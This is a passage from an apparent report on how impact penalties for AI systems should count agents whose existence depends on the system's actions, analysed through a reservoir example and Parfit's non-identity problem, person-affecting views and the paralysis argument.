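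The model also shows why slow damage is the hard case. If a draw-down starts to hurt the town only in year 60, on the fast assumption three quarters of the residents it hurts are added agents, whose losses don't count under the narrow restriction.

### Different people, similar lives

Two worlds can hold entirely different people without differing in how well people live. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, suggest that our choices may change the identities of many or most of the wild animals born in the next century, with little if any effect on how many live at each level of welfare. They estimate that this involves perhaps 10¹³ mammals and 10¹⁶ vertebrates.

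Their paper therefore ignores identity when it measures the part of a population that a choice leaves unaffected. For each level of welfare, the unaffected part contains the smallest number of individuals at that level in any possible outcome. In the reservoir example, the baseline and action E both have two people at 10, so the unaffected part contains two people. The baseline and D′ have no welfare level in common, so the unaffected part is empty, even though the same three residents exist in both. A designer can infer little about the number of unaffected lives from a large number of shared agents, or vice versa.

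A system can also predict how well off future people will be much better than it can predict who they will be. It might reasonably estimate that the town's children will grow up short of water, but it can't know which children will be born. Parfit thinks a great many choices affect who will live, and how many, in ways that nobody can predict. In most such cases, he says, we can ignore these effects and act as if the same people would live whatever we chose. He doesn't extend this to policies like depleting a resource, where we know in advance that the people who end up with too little would not have existed under the other policy. A reservoir system that plans a century ahead could know the same about its own draw-downs.

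### What discounting hides

A reward function with a discount factor gives less weight to later years, and so to the years in which the two populations have separated. In the fast version of the model, with a steady discount rate of r per year, the share of the total weight that falls on shared people is

1 − (1 − e^(−80r)) / (80r)

This comes to about 75% at a discount rate of 5% a year, 31% at 1%, and 4% at 0.1%. In a forecast that stops after 20 years, 87.5% of the years of life belong to shared people, so stopping there has a similar effect to a high discount rate.

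A 5% discount rate reduces the problem only by shrinking everything that happens late, including losses to people who exist in both worlds. A loss in year 60 counts about a nineteenth as much as the same loss today. If the penalty also leaves out people who exist in only one world, it counts about 1.3% of a loss that falls equally on all residents in that year.

Parfit discusses the same rate for nuclear waste. At 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years, and he calls such a discount indefensible. Someone who shoots an arrow into a distant wood and wounds a stranger isn't excused by the distance, and he thinks distance in time is no excuse either. Later effects are often less certain, which is a good reason to give forecasts of them less weight, but he thinks the link between time and uncertainty is too loose to justify a fixed yearly rate.

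### Software agents

A human population can turn over only as fast as people are born and die. A population of software agents can turn over faster, because a single command can start or stop thousands of them. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the AI company Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Whether such agents have any welfare, and so whether a penalty should count them, is a separate question. If a penalty should count them, then who exists changes from hour to hour.

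The model's straight-line decline also applies to agents with a shorter lifespan. Suppose each agent runs for one hour, starting times are evenly spread, and an action changes every later start. After 30 minutes, half of the running agents are shared by both worlds, and after an hour none are. With 30,000 running at a time, 720,000 agents would run in a day. A command to shut down the platform would immediately reduce the number of shared running agents to zero.

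It is less clear what makes two of these agents the same. Stopping 30,000 runs removes nobody if the agent is the trained model that all the runs are copies of, but if each run is an agent, it ends 30,000 of them and prevents any that would have started later. Timing also matters less than it does for people. An operator can save a run and resume it the next day, or start the same program an hour late with the same inputs and random numbers. Under most ways of matching records, the late run would count as the same agent.

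## Should the penalty count only agents present in both worlds?

Whatever rule a designer uses to match the records in two forecasts, some records may end up without a partner. The narrow restriction drops them. It keeps the sum of shortfalls and changes only its range:

penalty = Σ over shared agents i of max(0, vᵢ(baseline) − vᵢ(action world))

A programmer could adopt this rule by accident, since skipping incomplete records is a common way to handle missing data. But there are also serious reasons to choose it.

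### Why leave the others out?

A loss seems to require someone who suffers it. Ann can complain if the system lets her tap run dry, but if it changes how people in the town spend their evenings and Cy's parents never conceive him as a result, he never exists to complain. Philosophers call this idea the person-affecting intuition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Parfit's summary of it: "what is bad must be bad for someone". The philosopher Jan Narveson said that we favour making people happy but are neutral about creating happy people.

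Under this rule, the designer also doesn't have to assign a value to not existing. *The Time-Relative Account of Interests* gives the usual argument that existing can't be better or worse for someone than never existing. If existing were better for Eve, never existing would be worse for her. But Eve doesn't exist in the baseline, so there is nobody for it to be worse for. On this view, the empty cells in the reservoir table should stay empty, and any number a designer enters is made up. In Craft-World, a made-up 0 gave the system a reason to prevent an agent from existing.

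The narrow restriction also means the system doesn't have to judge how many people there should be. A policy that leads to 100 births and one that leads to 10,000 get the same score if the shared agents fare equally well under both. Most towns would not want their reservoir controller to prefer one number of births to another. A system that maximised total welfare would have to make that judgement, and it would run into what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: for any population of people whose lives go very well, total welfare is higher in some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living.

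A penalty that counts only agents present in both worlds still includes a birth's effects on those agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a couple who could have a third child, who would be very happy but would burden the two children they already have. If each sibling loses 1, the penalty is 2, however happy the third child would be. *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit 2017) describes a woman, Sarah, who can conceive only children with a disease that causes no trouble until it kills them at the age of forty. Parfit expects most of us to think it permissible for Sarah to have such a child, since its life would probably be well worth living. The rule fits this judgement, because a system that helped her conceive would incur no penalty for the child's early death.

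Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* challenges such views with cases in which one person divides into two. The reservoir example poses a problem for the narrow restriction without relying on such an unusual case.

### The same damage, two scores

These are the scores for the three actions, worked out from the reservoir table:

| Action | Ann's shortfall | Ben's shortfall | Child's shortfall | Penalty |
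|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: draw-down, different child | 0 | 0 | no term | 0 |
| D′: draw-down, same child | 0 | 0 | 8 − 3 = 5 | 5 |
| E: repairs, different child | 0 | 0 | no term | 0 |

The 0 for the repairs looks right, because they leave nobody worse off and the next generation does well. The 0 for D is harder to accept. The child starts life equally badly under both draw-downs, but the system is penalized only if the child is Cy. D and E also get the same score, although D leads to a child with 3 and E to a child with 12.

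Parfit describes two medical programmes that isolate this feature. Either of two conditions in a woman can give her child the same disability. If she has the first, a simple treatment during pregnancy protects the child. The second is untreatable but always disappears within two months, so she can wait and then conceive a different child without the disability. One programme would test pregnant women and treat those with the first condition. The other would test women who plan to conceive and advise those with the second condition to wait. Each would prevent 1,000 cases a year, but there is money for only one.

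Suppose both programmes run in the baseline and an AI system has to cancel one. If it cancels the pregnancy tests, 1,000 children a year have a disability they would otherwise have avoided, and each of them has a shortfall. If it cancels the tests before conception, 1,000 children a year also have the disability, but none of them would otherwise have existed, so the penalty is 0. It would still be 0 if the tests before conception prevented 100,000 cases a year and the pregnancy tests prevented one. Parfit is inclined to call the two programmes equally worthwhile, and he would prefer the tests before conception if they prevented even a few more cases.

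### The non-identity problem

Parfit compares two choices that lead to similar leaks. In the first, a lazy technician never checks a tank of nuclear waste, and the leak kills and injures people who would have been born anyway, so his choice is worse for them. In the second, a community chooses an energy policy, which Parfit calls the Risky Policy, that raises living standards for two centuries and then causes a leak. By that time the policy has also changed who is born, so the community's choice is worse for nobody who ever lives, provided the victims' lives are worth living on the whole.

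In a third case, Depletion, there is no accident. A community uses up certain resources instead of conserving them. Life is slightly better for two centuries and then, for many centuries, much worse than it would have been, though still worth living. Action D is Depletion on the scale of one town. Four premises lead to the conclusion that there is nothing bad about it:

1. If the community had conserved its resources, the people who live with the shortage would never have existed.
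2. Their lives are worth living, so existing with the shortage is not worse for them than never existing.
3. Nobody else is worse off. The earlier generations gain a little, and the people who would have lived under Conservation never exist, so there is nobody for whom their absence is a loss.
4. One outcome cannot be worse than another if it is worse for no one.

The non-identity problem is that each premise looks reasonable, yet most people find the conclusion very hard to believe. The first premise rests on facts about conception. The second and third rest on the details of the case and the assumption that never existing is not worse for anyone. The fourth is a general moral principle that Parfit calls the Narrow Telic Principle, "telic" because it concerns outcomes rather than acts. He thinks it is deeply mistaken.

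In a side-effect penalty, the facts behind the first three premises come from the forecasts, but the fourth premise is built into the formula by the words "over shared agents". Because of those words, any action that leaves no shared agent with a shortfall scores 0, whatever the forecast contains about anyone else. Raising the weight β doesn't help, since β times 0 is still 0.

If a bad effect is worse for nobody, that fact could remove the objection to it, weaken the objection, or make no difference. Parfit distinguishes these three views and holds the third. As a test, he asks people to remember a time when they worried about future generations but had not yet noticed that our choices affect who will exist, and to consider whether they worried less once they noticed. Parfit did not. He first assumed that most people would agree with him, but by 2017 he reported that some still accepted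 the first view and many the second.

We can write the three answers as a penalty of 5 × w for action D, where the weight w is 0, between 0 and 1, or 1. The 5 is the difference between Cy's 8 and Dee's 3, so any weight above 0 requires comparing two different children, which the narrow restriction rules out.

### Accepting the verdict

A few philosophers, including David Heyd and David Boonin, accept that a choice like Depletion is not wrong. Boonin also tries to explain why this verdict seems so implausible. He argues that when people are badly off in ordinary life, something has usually made them worse off. We find it hard to keep in mind that this is not so in unusual cases like Depletion, so we see a wrong there too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which discusses both philosophers, questions this explanation because people who have the distinction clearly in mind still think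 the community ought to conserve.

Boonin's position supports the narrow penalty less than it seems to. As Parfit reads him, he agrees that choices like Depletion make things go much worse, and denies only that they are wrong. He compares them to not making a fairly small donation that would save a distant child's life. Things go worse than they might have, but most people would not call this wrong. A side-effect penalty measures what an action does to the world. If D makes the world worse, a penalty of 0 is inaccurate, whether or not choosing D is wrong.

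The comparison with charity also relies on the idea that people may refuse to make sacrifices. Conserving the water leaves Ann and Ben with 1 less each, but suppose they had 10 either way. Then D's only effect is that a child with 3 exists instead of a child with 8, and the penalty is still 0. Parfit answers Boonin with a case like this. In Boonin's own example, Wilma avoids the inconvenience of taking some pills and so conceives a child with a disease instead of a different, healthy child. Parfit holds that it is wrong to make things go much worse when some alternative would be worse for nobody and has no other moral flaw. Boonin might reply that such alternatives are rare, because avoiding the worse outcome usually requires a significant sacrifice. Parfit answers that even one clear exception would refute the principle that an act is *never* wrong if it is worse for no one.

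### Counting lives that are bad in themselves

Unlike Parfit's argument, the narrow sum does not need the second premise, that the lives in question are worth living. Dee is an added agent, so her welfare isn't counted, and D would score 0 even if the depleted reservoir left her with a life of constant suffering. Heyd accepts something close to this. He thinks comparing a life with never existing makes no sense, so even a wretched life cannot be worse for the person who has it.

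Most defenders of narrow views don't go that far. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, describes a person-affecting view on which there is no requirement to create happy people but there is a requirement not to create miserable ones. The usual name for this pair of claims is the procreation asymmetry. A designer can build it in with a second sum:

penalty = Σ over shared agents of their shortfalls + Σ over added agents j of max(0, −vⱼ(action world))

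With the clause, action D scores 2 if Dee has −2. If she has 3, as in the original table, D still scores 0, so the clause removes the worst case but leaves the non-identity problem unsolved. The score also still depends on who is miserable. If Cy ends up with −2 instead, under D′, his shortfall alone is 10, compared with a score of 2 when it is Dee.

The clause has its own flaw, since it can penalize an improvement. Suppose a drought is coming, and the child born in the baseline will have −5. If the system eases the drought a little, a different child is born instead, with −2. The penalty for this improvement is 2, while the penalty for doing nothing is 0. If the same child had gone from −5 to −2, the penalty would have been 0. The difference arises because the clause compares an added agent with zero and does not count the misery the action prevented. A designer could subtract the prevented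 misery, but then gains to some agents would offset losses to others, which the original formula was meant to rule out.

Philosophers object to the clause on different grounds. To count Dee's −2 against the action, a designer has to say that a life can be bad for someone without being worse for them than the alternative. McMahan, in *Compensation for Wrongful Life*, accepts this but notes that if causing a miserable person to exist is bad for that person, causing a well-off person to exist seems to be good for that person, and there should be some moral reason to do it. Parfit argues similarly about Sam, who will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. We can say that Sam's life would be bad because suffering is bad in itself, without claiming that he would have been better off unborn. But then happiness is presumably good in itself too, and Parfit allows at most that our reasons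 not to harm are stronger than our reasons to benefit.

This objection is strong against a moral theory but weaker against a penalty. The formula already ignores gains to everyone, including Ann and Ben, so a designer who leaves out the good of a happy new life is not singling out new people. The difficulty returns with agents who exist in the baseline but not if the system acts. If a life of 8 is a benefit to Cy in the baseline, then an action that prevents his birth takes away a benefit, and the designer needs a reason not to count this as a loss.

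### Harm without being worse off

Other replies reject the idea that harm requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example by Seana Shiffrin in which someone drops a gold bar on you as a gift. The bar harms you when it hits your head, even if the gold more than makes up for the injury. Elizabeth Harman holds that an action harms people if it causes them to be in a bad state, such as pain, disease, disability or death. On her view, D can harm Dee even though Dee would not otherwise have existed. On a related proposal, bringing someone into a life below some normal threshold of quality harms them.

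The threshold version is easy to turn into a penalty by adding up how far each person in the action world falls below a level T, but the result depends on T. With T = 6, both draw-downs score 3 and the repairs score 0, which looks clearly better than the narrow sum. With T = 2, both draw-downs score 0. With T = 11, the baseline itself scores 5, because Ann, Ben and Cy all fall short. Harman's list avoids the threshold but has a similar difficulty. Every life contains some pain and ends in death, so every birth, including Eve's, adds to the penalty. A designer could subtract the harms that occur in the baseline, but that would mean comparing harms to different people, Eve and Cy.

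Parfit has a more general objection. He compares Sarah with Clare, whose child will also die at forty if she conceives now. Unlike Sarah, Clare could wait two months and have a different child who would live to eighty. Most of us think Clare should wait. Yet if she doesn't, she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers, and Sarah does nothing wrong. The objection to Clare's choice must therefore lie in what she could have done instead, not in any harm to her actual child. Parfit uses the same comparison against the reply that Clare violates her child's rights.

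Molly Gardner's account of harm tries to restore the comparison with an alternative. It holds that a state harms you if you would have been better off, in the relevant respect, had you existed without it. Dee would have been better off had she existed with a full reservoir, so D harms her. Johansson (2018), in *The Subject of Harm in Non-Identity Cases*, replies that the account counts too much as harm. He imagines a surgeon who gives a blind man normal sight, when by chance her assistant's extra work might have made his sight even better. On Gardner's account, the operation can harm the man, although the surgeon had no way to do better.

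The same problem arises in the reservoir case. Suppose a lucky rainfall would have raised Eve from 12 to 20, and a full reservoir would have given Dee 8. By this measure, E harms Eve by 8 and D harms Dee by 5, so the repairs get the larger penalty. In both cases, the measure penalizes the system for not providing a benefit that none of its actions could have provided.

### One child made of two

Johansson also explores a stranger reply, that somebody may be worse off after all. Wilma's actual child is Will, and the healthy child she could have had is Liam. If merely possible people exist in some non-concrete way, as the philosopher Timothy Williamson argues, then there may also be a compound individual, whom Johansson names William, with Will and Liam as his parts. William has Will's brain, and therefore Will's experiences and level of welfare. If Wilma had waited, he would have had Liam's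 instead, so her choice makes him worse off.

In the reservoir example, this gives the scores that the narrow sum couldn't. The compound of Cy and Dee has 8 in the baseline and 3 under D, a shortfall of 5, the same as Cy's under D′. The compound of Cy and Eve goes from 8 to 12 under E, so it has no shortfall.

But there are too many compounds. If Cy and Dee form one, so do Cy, Dee and any other children their parents might have had, and each of those compounds also drops from 8 to 3. With ten other possible children, 1,024 compounds contain both Cy and Dee, and their drops add up to 5,120. Johansson suggests we might count overlapping individuals as one in ordinary contexts, which would bring the total back to 5.

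Other compounds cause a different problem. Ann and Cy together have 18 in the baseline, if their welfare can be added, but only Ann's 10 under E, so the repairs would incur a penalty of 8. Johansson raises the corresponding problem in ethics, that the view seems to imply we harm someone whenever we fail to create a happy person. He doesn't accept the view, and suspects that the right answer is either Boonin's or the impersonal approach, which considers overall welfare regardless of who has it.

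To get sensible scores, a designer would have to count only compounds that join a missing child to the child born in its place. But a program that can identify those pairs can compare the two children's welfare levels directly, so the compounds are unnecessary.

### The penalty as a safeguard

A designer might accept all this and still sum the penalty only over agents present in both worlds. The penalty is meant as a safeguard rather than a complete ethical theory, so designers can add it without first settling what we owe to future generations.

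Two of Parfit's principles help to state this reply. Under the Narrow Telic Principle, D cannot be worse if it is worse for no one. Under the Weak Narrow Principle, an outcome is *in one way* worse if it is worse for people, but it can also be worse in other ways, so this principle leaves open whether D is worse. The designer who calls the penalty a safeguard presumably holds the weak principle, which is much easier to defend. But the formula returns 0 in either case, and a system that maximises reward cannot tell whether that 0 means "no objection" or "not assessed".

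The reply therefore holds when something else assesses what the penalty leaves out. A second penalty on the water level would do this for the reservoir, since D and D′ lower the water by the same amount whoever is born. A person who reviews any plan with effects beyond a few decades would also do this. The reply also holds when a task's effects end quickly, because almost everyone affected is then a shared agent. Even slow damage often reaches some shared agents. Heyd points out that a person who buries broken glass in a wood before conceiving a child may injure a neighbour's child, who would have existed anyway. If D also left Ann worse off by 1, D would score 1, but that would be a small part of the damage.

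The case for counting only agents present in both worlds is much weaker when the penalty is the only protection. Adding a separate rule for each slow kind of damage would bring back the list that a general penalty was meant to replace. People can usually live with a safeguard that is too cautious, but for long-term depletion this restriction is predictably not cautious enough. When the system can choose either draw-down, the penalty is 5 for the one that doesn't affect Cy's conception and 0 for the one that causes someone else to exist in his place.

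## What happens if everyone in either world counts?

The narrow restriction gives action D a 0 because it leaves out both Cy, whom the action prevents, and Dee, whom it creates. A designer can put them back by filling the empty cells in the reservoir table with a number. The natural choice is 0, the point above which a life is worth living. The penalty then becomes

penalty = Σ over agents i in either world of max(0, vᵢ(baseline) − vᵢ(action world))

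with vᵢ = 0 in any world where agent i never exists. This is the either-world count. As before, one agent's gain does not cancel another's loss.

| Agent | Shortfall under D | Shortfall under D′ | Shortfall under E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cy | 8 − 0 = 8 | 8 − 3 = 5 | 8 − 0 = 8 |
| Dee | 0 (gains 3) | in neither world | in neither world |
| Eve | in neither world | in neither world | 0 (gains 12) |
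| **Penalty** | **8** | **5** | **8** |

Action D now gets a penalty, but the order of the scores is strange. D is penalized more than D′, although both draw-downs leave the town with 11, 11 and 3. The repairs are penalized as much as D, although they lead to a happier child. The penalty for a missing child depends only on how well that child would have lived. The new child's welfare makes no difference as long as it is at least 0, and the score would still be 8 if Cy's parents had no child at all.

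The either-world count corrects the worst fault of the narrow restriction. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, describe a choice between two futures that are equally good for everyone now alive. In one, future people have excellent lives, and in the other, the same number of different people have hellish lives. The narrow restriction scores a move from the first to the second as 0. The either-world count penalizes it twice, once for the excellent lives lost and once for the hellish lives created. A move in the opposite direction gets no penalty. The count goes wrong in cases like the repairs, where the baseline lives are good and the new ones are better.

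### What the zero assumes

In Craft-World, the zero for an absent agent was a programming convenience. Here it amounts to claiming that never existing is exactly 8 worse for Cy than a life of 8.

Many philosophers deny that never existing can be worse for anyone. John Broome gave the best-known version of the argument, which is that without Eve there would be nobody for it to be worse for. Bykvist, in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, also rejects giving never existing a value of zero. He holds that nothing has value for you if you don't exist, "not even neutral value".

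Arrhenius and Rabinowicz argue that Eve's life can be better for her than never existing, even though they agree that never existing would not have been worse for her. They treat "better for" as a relation between a person and two states of affairs, which can hold only if all three exist. All three exist if Eve is alive, but if she had never lived, the person would be missing. To decide which state is better for her, they suggest imagining what her guardian angel would prefer for her sake. The angel would prefer a good life to no life, and no life to a miserable one. This preference doesn't require assigning any level of welfare to someone who does not exist.

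Greaves and Cusbert (2022), in *Comparing Existence and Non-Existence*, argue that one outcome can be better than another for a person even in a world where that person doesn't exist. They conclude that the comparison is coherent, whether or not it is ever true. Holtug (2001), in *On the value of coming into existence*, holds that not coming into existence can, in an important sense, harm a person. Johansson (2010), in *Being and Betterness*, thinks Holtug's defence fails but reaches a similar view about existence on other grounds. Ingmar Persson claims that never existing is worse for merely possible people than a good life would be. *Persson's merely possible persons* replies that his argument is invalid and has false premises.

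Melinda Roberts argues that a person who doesn't exist has zero wellbeing, because such a person has no properties and an empty set of properties adds up to zero. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find this contradictory, because having zero wellbeing would itself be a property.

How much of this a penalty needs depends on what the system does. To penalize the creation of a miserable person, a designer needs only the claim that a life can be worse for someone than never existing. That person exists once the system has acted, so Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's view is enough. Cy's case is harder because he never exists if the system takes action D, and on their view D is then not worse for him. But if the system did nothing, Cy would exist, and the baseline would be better for him than D. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz allow facts of this kind to count when we rank outcomes. A designer who adopts their view can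 therefore penalize D, as long as the score ranks the two worlds and is not presented as a measure of harm to a victim.

Their view also suggests that never existing should score 0, because the angel ranks it below every good life and above every bad one. This does not settle whether a missing life of 8 matters as much as a loss of 8 to someone alive. The count gives them equal weight, so preventing Cy's existence counts as much as killing him at birth. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Note on Pummer’s “Worseness of nonexistence”*, Pummer's argument similarly suggests that failing to create people can be as bad as cutting an existing life short. Most people would probably find that hard to accept.

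### A fixed charge for doing anything

A system that runs a real reservoir changes far more than one birth. Suppose the town has 100 births a year, every child in the baseline would have 8, and the share of births that differ from the baseline rises evenly from 0 to 100% over a century. By then, 5,000 of the baseline's 10,000 children have not been born, and the penalty for them is 40,000. Every later century adds another 80,000, so the total depends mostly on how far ahead the designer forecasts. The penalty applies even if the new residents live as well as the missing ones would have. The penalty for doing nothing is 0 by definition, because the formula then compares the baseline with itself.

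The penalty is also much the same for careful and reckless actions, because any action that replaces the town's later population loses everyone the baseline would have contained.

Changing β, the weight on the penalty, does not help, because a weight low enough for the system to make the repairs gives it almost no reason to protect the living. Suppose the repairs are worth 100 units of task reward, and the forecast covers one century. The system makes the repairs only if β × 40,000 is less than 100, so β must be below 0.0025. At that weight, if the repairs also reduced Ann's lifetime welfare from 10 to 0, the weighted penalty would rise by at most 0.025 units.

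### The paralysis argument

Philosophers have reached a similar result about people. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, show that common moral rules about harm seem to imply that we should do as little as possible. They find this conclusion absurd and infer that something is wrong with the usual understanding of the rules.

Suppose someone drives to the supermarket for milk. The drive slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day, and the delay creates a significant risk that a different child is born. This child grows up, drives a car and changes other births in turn. Over time, people who exist because of the trip will cause some fatal accidents and prevent others. MacAskill and Mogensen compare this to rolling magic dice for a prize of $1, when one range of results saves a life and the other kills someone. They think that on standard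 views about harm, you ought not to roll.

The argument relies on two asymmetries. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing the same harm, and stronger than reasons to provide an equal benefit. The penalty has both asymmetries in a more extreme form. Harm that the system only allows adds nothing to the penalty because the baseline contains it too, and benefits do not affect the penalty. The premise about births applies to the penalty unchanged.

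MacAskill and Mogensen also discuss whether staying still always counts as merely allowing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until she suffocates, they think you have done more than let her die. This question doesn't arise for a penalty with a do-nothing baseline, because the score for staying still is 0 even in that case.

The two arguments also differ in who suffers the loss. MacAskill and Mogensen are mainly concerned with people who would have existed anyway, such as a pedestrian killed by a driver who exists only because of the trip for milk. They expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected by an act owes their existence to it. Even on Parfit's shorter estimate of one or two centuries, there are decades in which accidents can happen to shared agents. The narrow restriction counts the pedestrian, so MacAskill and Mogensen's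 argument is a problem for that rule too. The either-world count leads to paralysis even without accidents, because it already treats Cy's absence as a loss.

MacAskill and Mogensen think the best solution is to act for the sake of the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. Long-term benefits can then outweigh long-term harms, though morality becomes extremely demanding. The either-world count rules out this solution because it ignores all gains, however large.

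### Averaging before subtracting

Another reply to the paralysis argument considers each person's prospects before the act. The drive is no more likely to harm any particular person than to help them, so it seems justifiable to everyone in advance. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, also looks for a solution in the risks before the act. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this reply. They imagine a community that buys an ambulance whose on-board AI will run over a pedestrian if necessary to save a greater number of patients. They think it would be wrong for the community to use it, even though it may improve everyone's prospects.

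A designer can still build the reply into a penalty by averaging each agent's welfare across the possible cases before subtracting. The harm measure by Richens and colleagues instead calculates the loss in each case and then averages the losses.

Suppose the reservoir system doesn't know who will be born, and each of 1,000 possible children is equally likely to be the next child whatever the system does. In the baseline, each has an expected welfare of 8/1,000, or 0.008. The draw-down lowers this to 0.003, a shortfall of 0.005 for each of the 1,000 children, so its penalty is 5. The repairs raise it to 0.012, so their penalty is 0. This version of the penalty and its scores were worked out for this report. An action that replaces the whole later population with equally happy people also scores 0, so the fixed penalty for changing who exists disappears.

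These scores look right, but they depend on the system not knowing who will be born. As its predictions improve, the penalty for the repairs rises from 0 towards 8, even though the repairs are no worse. The ambulance example also shows that a system that averages first could kill a random resident without penalty if the plan improved everyone's prospects beforehand.

### Letting gains cancel losses

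A simpler repair lets one agent's gain offset another's loss:

penalty = max(0, total welfare in the baseline − total welfare in the action world)

Absent agents add 0 to both totals, so the formula works without tracking individual agents. The baseline total is 28. Both draw-downs give 25, so they score 3, and the repairs give 32, so they score 0. The fixed charge disappears here too.

The designer gives up the protection of individuals, which was the reason for ignoring gains. If the system takes 9 from Ann and causes an additional child to be born with 9, the penalty is 0.

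With larger numbers, this leads to the repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show how their own view can lead to it in two steps. Suppose, using numbers invented for this report, that only Ann and Ben exist, with a welfare of 10 each. The first step raises both to 11 and adds 98 people with 0.5 each. If a life worth living is better for someone than never existing, this step is better for everyone in either world. The second step gives all 100 people a welfare of 1, which makes them equal and raises the total from 71 to 100. If both steps are improvements, 100 people with 1 are better than two people with 10. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz say we could take this as an argument for accepting the conclusion, or as a reason to be cautious about the principle behind the first step.

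The penalty on totals scores a direct move from the first world to the last as 0, although Ann and Ben lose 9 each. The either-world count scores the same move as 18.

### Counting new lives only when they are bad

The either-world count consists of the shortfalls of shared agents, the good lives of missing agents, and the bad lives of added agents. The fixed charge comes almost entirely from the missing agents. According to the procreation asymmetry, only a possible child's misery bears on whether to create the child. This offers a principled reason to drop the missing agents from the count, which leaves the narrow restriction with the extra clause for miserable lives.

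It is hard to explain why misery should count and happiness should not. Nebel (2019), in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, suggests an answer based on conditional desires. Suppose you want to scratch your nose if it itches. An itch that you can't scratch is worse than no itch, but an itch that you can scratch need not be better than no itch. Nebel proposes that everything good for a person is good only on some condition that requires the person to exist. Someone who never exists then misses nothing, just as someone without an itch does not miss scratching. A miserable life is like an itch that can't be scratched, so it is worse than never existing. A good life is not better than never existing, but it is not worse or equally good either.

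Nebel aims to explain how the asymmetry could be true, and he accepts that some people will reject his premises. For example, someone who thinks pleasure is unconditionally good has no reason to accept them.

Leaving out the missing agents reduces the fixed penalty but doesn't remove it. Suppose an action replaces 1,000 births with 1,000 others, and in both worlds 990 of the children have a welfare of 8 and the other 10 have −5. Counting everyone in either world gives a penalty of 990 × 8 + 10 × 5 = 7,970. Without the missing agents, the penalty is still 50, even though the action doesn't increase the number of miserable people.

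Nebel discusses a related objection. Suppose we could create many happy people and one person whose life falls just short of being worth living. On his view, this is worse for one person and better for nobody, so it seems wrong, however many happy people there are. He replies that an act can be worse for someone and better for nobody without being wrong. To show this, he describes three options and three people, each of whom exists under two of the options and does slightly better under one of those two. Every option is then worse for somebody than one of the others and better for nobody, so a rule against such options would forbid all three. A designer can't use this reply to defend the penalty, because a sum of shortfalls penalizes any action that is worse for someone, even a permissible one.

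The larger drawback is that D and E both score 0 again. The designer has removed most of the pressure towards inaction but brought back the non-identity problem.

### Discounting

A designer could instead keep the missing agents and give later births less weight. With a steady discount rate of r per year, the charge for the town's missing children over an unlimited future is

8 × (1 − e^(−100r)) / r²

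This is about 50,600 at a discount rate of 1% a year and 3,200 at 5%. The designer would need a rate of about 89% to bring it down to 10, the welfare of Ann's whole life. A loss ten years from now would then count for about 0.013% of the same loss today, so the system would have almost no reason to avoid damage that takes a decade to appear.

Leaving out improbable effects has a different problem. The philosopher James Lenman holds that effects that even an ideally conscientious person couldn't foresee are generally irrelevant to whether an act is permissible. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that no single probability cut-off can be right. Suppose the chance that pressing a button will kill one person is just below the cut-off. If you then learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people, you should reconsider pressing it. In the reservoir example, each possible child is very unlikely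 to be born, so a cut-off applied child by child would exclude all of them. The system would then ignore the effects of a shortage on the next child, even though some child will almost certainly be born.

The last option is to multiply the losses of missing agents by a weight w between 0 and 1. The designer can make the fixed penalty as small as they like by lowering w, but D and E both score 8 × w, so no choice of w penalizes the draw-down more than the repairs.

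## Can a different agent stand in for a missing one?

The wide restriction compares Cy with the child born in his place. It measures Dee's 3 after the draw-down and Eve's 12 after the repairs against Cy's 8 in the baseline. The narrow restriction and the either-world count do not make this comparison.

People often make this kind of comparison without noticing. In Parfit's example, Clare can conceive now or wait two months, and a friend might tell her that conceiving now would be worse for her child. Parfit points out that this is false if "her child" means a particular person, because the child she would conceive now would otherwise never exist. It is true if "her child" means whoever turns out to be her child, since that child would live to forty if she conceives now and to eighty if she waits.

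### What each world gives its own people

Parfit's Wide Principle holds that one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less than the other would have, even if the people are different. Following McMahan, Parfit assumes that someone who comes to exist with a life worth living receives an "existential benefit", although never existing would not have been worse for them. Dee receives a benefit of 3 under D, and Cy would have received 8 in the baseline. D is therefore in one way worse than the baseline because it benefits people less, although it is worse for nobody.

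The wide principle gives the same result as the Weak Narrow Principle when the same people exist in both outcomes, but the results differ when different people exist. In one of Parfit's cases, either Mary lives to 70 and Kate to 50, or Kate lives to 60 and Ruth to 25. The second outcome is better for Kate and worse for nobody, so a narrow penalty would be 0 for a system that replaced the first outcome with the second. Parfit thinks that ignoring the difference between Mary's seventy years and Ruth's twenty-five is an obvious mistake.

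In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit considered the wide principle and rejected it because it seemed to lead to the repugnant conclusion. *On Parfit's Wide Dual Principle* (2019) describes his return to the principle more than thirty years later. By then he thought he should have distinguished between giving people a larger total benefit and giving each person a larger benefit. His Wide Dual Principle counts both as ways of benefiting people more. Suppose either a million people exist at well-being level 1,000 or a hundred billion exist at level 1. The larger population has a hundred times the total benefit, but each person in it gets a thousandth as much. Parfit thinks the difference per person matters more, so he prefers the million.

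A designer could turn the total version into a penalty by comparing the missing agents as a group with the added agents as a group:

penalty = Σ over shared agents of their shortfalls + max(0, total welfare of missing agents − total welfare of added agents)

This gives 5 for D, 5 for D′ and 0 for E. Comparing the average welfare of the two groups gives the same scores, because only one child is missing and only one is added. The two methods can give different scores when the number of missing children differs from the number added. If one child with welfare 8 is missing and four children with welfare 2 each are added, the totals are equal but the average falls by 6. To use the dual principle, the designer would need an exchange rate between the two measures, which Parfit doesn't supply. For instance, he leaves open whether N people at level 100 are better than 2N people at level 75.

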